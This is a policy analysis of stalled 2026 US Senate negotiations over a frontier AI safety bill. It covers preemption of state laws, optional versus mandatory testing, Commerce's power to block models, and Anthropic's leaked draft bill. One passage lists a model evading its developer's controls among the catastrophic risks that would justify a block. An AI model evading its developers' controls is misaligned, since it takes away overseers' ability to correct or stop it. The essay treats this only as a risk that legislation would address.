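Opponents of preemption want both the federal power and the state laws. In the September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked for strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. They asked for the government to write "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards and for compulsory independent audits covering models that companies use internally.

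These requests go well beyond current state law, so a federal law that met them would be stricter than the state laws it replaced. The floor would matter mainly later, when a danger appeared that Congress had not foreseen. California and New York each enacted a frontier law less than two years after SB 1047's veto, while Congress had not passed one by December 2026.

The coalition has less reason to fear a narrow preemption clause backed by serious federal testing than a broad one backed by a vague duty of care. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, criticized the June draft and said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act fails that sensible test for small developers and during its first year. The Senate draft would fail it more seriously if it ended the states' incident reports and audits without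 replacing them.

Illinois has a way to reduce duplication without preemption. Its law requires a state agency to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can comply with the state law by following those federal rules. The conditions for designation refer to incident reporting, though Latham & Watkins thinks federal rules on audits and risk assessments might also qualify. With clauses like this, a company would file one report under the stricter federal rule, and the state law would still apply if Congress weakened that rule or Commerce withdrew it.

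## Why the talks stalled and where the draft stands

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats in 2026. They could approve a bill in the Commerce Committee on their own, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster on the floor, so Cruz needed at least seven Democrats. On September 29 he told Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He added that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled.

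The negotiators had started from a weak position. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* describes a summer deadlock over technology bills. Blackburn was trying to win Trump's support for her own legislative package before the end of the year. Trump and Cruz seemed reluctant to back it, partly because the House was working on separate AI and child safety bills.

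Hopes that the bill would be introduced quickly faded after about a week. Cantwell posted her concerns on X on September 9, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, predicted difficulties for what was still the most likely AI safety bill of the year. Thune discussed the bill with Klobuchar on the evening of September 12. Two days later he said he was working with Cruz to reintroduce it "hopefully soon", according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*.

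By September 15 Thune was less hopeful, telling reporters "we'll see" whether the bill "gets any traction". Roll Call also quoted John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, who saw no solution close to a vote. The next day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window before the midterms "essentially shut". As the Senate began its last week before the election, only a fairly toothless measure on AI's electricity costs could plausibly pass, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

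A September 14 article by Kight and colleagues links Cruz to a bill that would force developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. So when Thune said nine days later that companies could opt into testing before release, he was probably describing the same Senate draft as Reuters' sources, not an older bill.

### Testing, rulemaking and state laws

Thune named two obstacles in his September 23 interview with Kight. Democrats wanted mandatory testing before release, and Cantwell wanted the Commerce Department to have the authority to write binding regulations. Thune feared that this authority could give the executive branch too much power.

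A developer that expects a bad result can decline an optional test. But a mandate covering only the largest developers would have changed little at first, because they already work with CAISI by agreement. It would mostly have mattered when one of them wanted to stop. Neither side appears to have publicly proposed such a mandate.

The dispute over rulemaking was also about who would decide what "reasonable steps" means. Commerce could use rulemaking authority to require, for example, that every large developer test a model without its safeguards, and companies would know this in advance. Without that authority, the secretary and the courts would have to work out the meaning one company at a time. Thune's worry is understandable, because an agency could turn a short duty of care into a long code without another vote in Congress, and a later administration could rewrite that code.

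But the June shutdown weakens his argument. Commerce stopped two models with a letter, while a new regulation normally requires a published proposal, a comment period and an explanation a court can review. Rulemaking power is therefore easier to check than the power Commerce had just used. Thune's own 2024 bill had Commerce write testing standards, so he probably objected to broad authority and could have accepted a narrow one.

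Preemption was probably an obstacle, though Thune did not list it as one. Roll Call reported that Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Optional testing makes preemption harder for a senator with that view to accept, because states would give up enforceable duties in exchange for a test that a company could refuse.

Cantwell was not part of the negotiations in mid-September, although she had given feedback earlier. Klobuchar was trying to recruit her and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, as cosponsors. The three senators may have found it easier to agree without Cantwell, but as the committee's top Democrat she could make other Democrats wary of the result. She published her own framework barely a week after the standstill became public.

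### Trump, Johnson and the other Republicans

Even if Klobuchar and Cantwell had agreed, the draft might not have become law. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". According to Kight and colleagues, he publicly insisted that he should have sole authority to regulate AI.

Thune thought Trump was more flexible than his posts suggested. After a private conversation with the president, he told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails and mainly disliked the "paranoia and noise" around the subject. Thune believed Trump wanted companies, rather than Congress or the administration, to work out how to secure their systems. Thune had reason to sound optimistic because he was promoting a bill, but Trump's September 29 accord with AI executives fits his account well.

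The accord doesn't show that Trump would have signed the Senate draft. His administration had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so he was not opposed to government power over AI companies. The draft would have let companies challenge such decisions in court, so a president who believes he already has the power to make them may see little benefit in the law.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's position was less clear. On September 14 he said "we may need to do something", but added that guardrails already existed and that corporate responsibility was a big part of the answer. The next day he said that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". He also told reporters that Congress was not the expert on AI, because its members were not in the laboratories with the developers. That is a fair argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but it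 also supports letting an expert agency write them, as Cantwell wanted.

CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the September recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Republican leaders gave no sign of agreeing. Obernolte, the lead Republican on the FRONTIER Act, doubted that a few more weeks in session would lead to a law. So even if the Senate had passed the draft in late September, the House would have been away and unable to vote on it.

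Two other Senate Republicans favored approaches without the draft's blocking power. John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted to require an AI kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably during the lame-duck session. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's description of the warnings as a hoax, but wanted the industry to regulate itself first and Congress to put some of the results into law later.

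*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked fast-track passage of two AI safety bills that month. One was presumably Warner's safety board bill. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, in the same week that Thune was asking for guardrails. Thune could schedule a vote, but there is little evidence that he had persuaded his own party.

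### Anthropic's objections and its own bill

Punchbowl's sources said the three senators were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's summary. Anthropic opposed the ongoing injunction power and wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of AI systems.

One date given for Newsquawk's item is July 30, but October 22 or 23 is more likely because the surrounding headlines include third-quarter company results and earnings estimates for October 23. Newsquawk's staff also wonder whether the dispute will delay the bill until the next session of Congress, a question that makes more sense in October than in July.

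The October date suggests that the senators resumed work after the standstill and came close to a deal, and that Anthropic objected about a week after its own bill leaked. If so, the injunction power would be the newest reported version of the blocking power, more than five weeks later than Reuters' account. That slightly strengthens the case that Commerce would have to go to court before it could stop a model. The October date also removes the main evidence that Cruz had joined the talks by July, when Klobuchar's announcement named only Thune as her partner.

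Punchbowl's account may give Anthropic too much blame. Senators can introduce a bill without a company's consent, and people involved in a failed negotiation have reasons to blame someone outside it. But Anthropic's support could have helped Klobuchar win over Democrats who worried that the bill was too weak, so its objection could plausibly have delayed the bill.

The bill Anthropic had been circulating is better evidence of what the company wanted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays POLITICO's description that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. BagheeraAltered's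 *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) adds that a federal judge, not an agency, would decide whether to halt the model.

On that description, Anthropic's list adds cyberattacks and loss of control to the threats that Cruz named, but leaves out nuclear weapons.

Anthropic can't have objected to every injunction, since its own bill relies on a judge. It's also unlikely to have objected just because the power would continue after release, since its bill covers a model's use too. Most likely, the company didn't want Commerce to be able to go to court whenever it judged a model unsafe, without first showing an imminent danger of mass harm. The public disclosure it requested would have been a small burden by comparison, because California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

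The bill's reporting deadline could also delay a block. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell Commerce. If they found the risk on day 5 of a 30-day assessment, they could wait until day 33 to report it.

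AI safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. The June shutdown supports that argument if the bill's conditions would have replaced Commerce's existing powers. Commerce did not have to show a risk of 50 casualties before sending its letter, and by Anthropic's account the weakness in Fable was minor. But a clear legal test would protect developers from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received.

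An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". By October 20 the company had said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices because it wanted to see its proposals in the form of a bill, and that the text did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and objects that a company's opening offer shows lawmakers what it will settle for. The objection is strong because negotiators rarely end up with a stricter law than the one the industry's most safety-minded company requested.

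Amodei distanced himself further on December 7. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task. His statement is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's earlier endorsement and makes it less clear which conditions Anthropic would accept in new talks.

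OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have taken a public position on the draft's blocking power. OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. In September it also followed Anthropic in promising to develop AI more slowly, and it suspended the training of its strongest models, according to Lau and colleagues. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared with Trump and Johnson at the White House on the day of the accord. But Anthropic's case shows that a company can support regulation in general and still oppose the blocking power, so the three companies' silence leaves a large gap in what is known about the bill's prospects.

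### What the election changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. By early December, no introduction or markup of the Senate draft had been reported. The current Congress ends on January 3, and any bill not enacted by then expires, so the senators would have had about four weeks to publish a text and get it through both houses. Their best chance would have been to attach it to a must-pass bill, such as one funding the government.

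The election also made a compromise more attractive to Republicans than it had been in September, because they could now expect a stricter bill in 2027. Democrats could expect more influence if they waited, and some may have feared that Congress would lose interest in the subject after passing a weak law. Hashim raised the same fear about Anthropic's bill. But if they waited, developers would go on releasing more capable models without a federal duty of care.

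Klobuchar will not be in the Senate to continue the work. She won the race for governor of Minnesota, and CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor* (2026) reports that she plans to choose her successor. That implies she will stay in the Senate until she becomes governor in early January, around when the new Congress begins. Minnesota will hold a special election for the seat in November 2027, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026).

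Her departure removes the only Democrat known to have negotiated the draft. Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule, and Cruz will lose the committee chair. Cantwell, who was not part of the talks in September, is the committee's senior Democrat and first in line to replace him under the Senate's usual practice. As chair, she could decide whether to hold a markup and which text to start from.

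The new majority has not voted on any part of the draft, but several Democrats have taken positions that bear on it.

| Part of the draft | Democratic positions by early December |
|---|---|
| Duty of care | No prominent Democrat appears to have rejected it; a House Democrat's October draft would also make it easier to sue developers |
| Testing | Cantwell wants it to be mandatory |
| Commerce's role | Cantwell wants Commerce to have rulemaking authority |
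| Blocking power | Cantwell would go further and bar a release until an independent audit confirms that the model meets federal standards |
| Preemption | Cantwell opposes it if the federal standard is too weak; Trahan accepts some of it in the FRONTIER Act |

House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called in September for slower AI development and cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing. That makes the FRONTIER Act a natural starting point in the House, although some Democrats disliked its preemption clause. If the Senate started from Cantwell's framework instead, House and Senate Democrats would have to settle their differences before negotiating with Republicans.

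Unless Democrats change the filibuster rule, they will almost certainly still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Thune and Cruz are obvious people to ask, since both have already supported some federal oversight of frontier models.

Cruz has also said that a federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws. If Democrats made testing mandatory and dropped preemption, he would get less than he had been negotiating for as chairman. A likelier bargain would trade mandatory testing for preemption of only the few state duties that the federal law replaced. Cantwell has left room for this, because she objects specifically to preemption under a weak federal standard.
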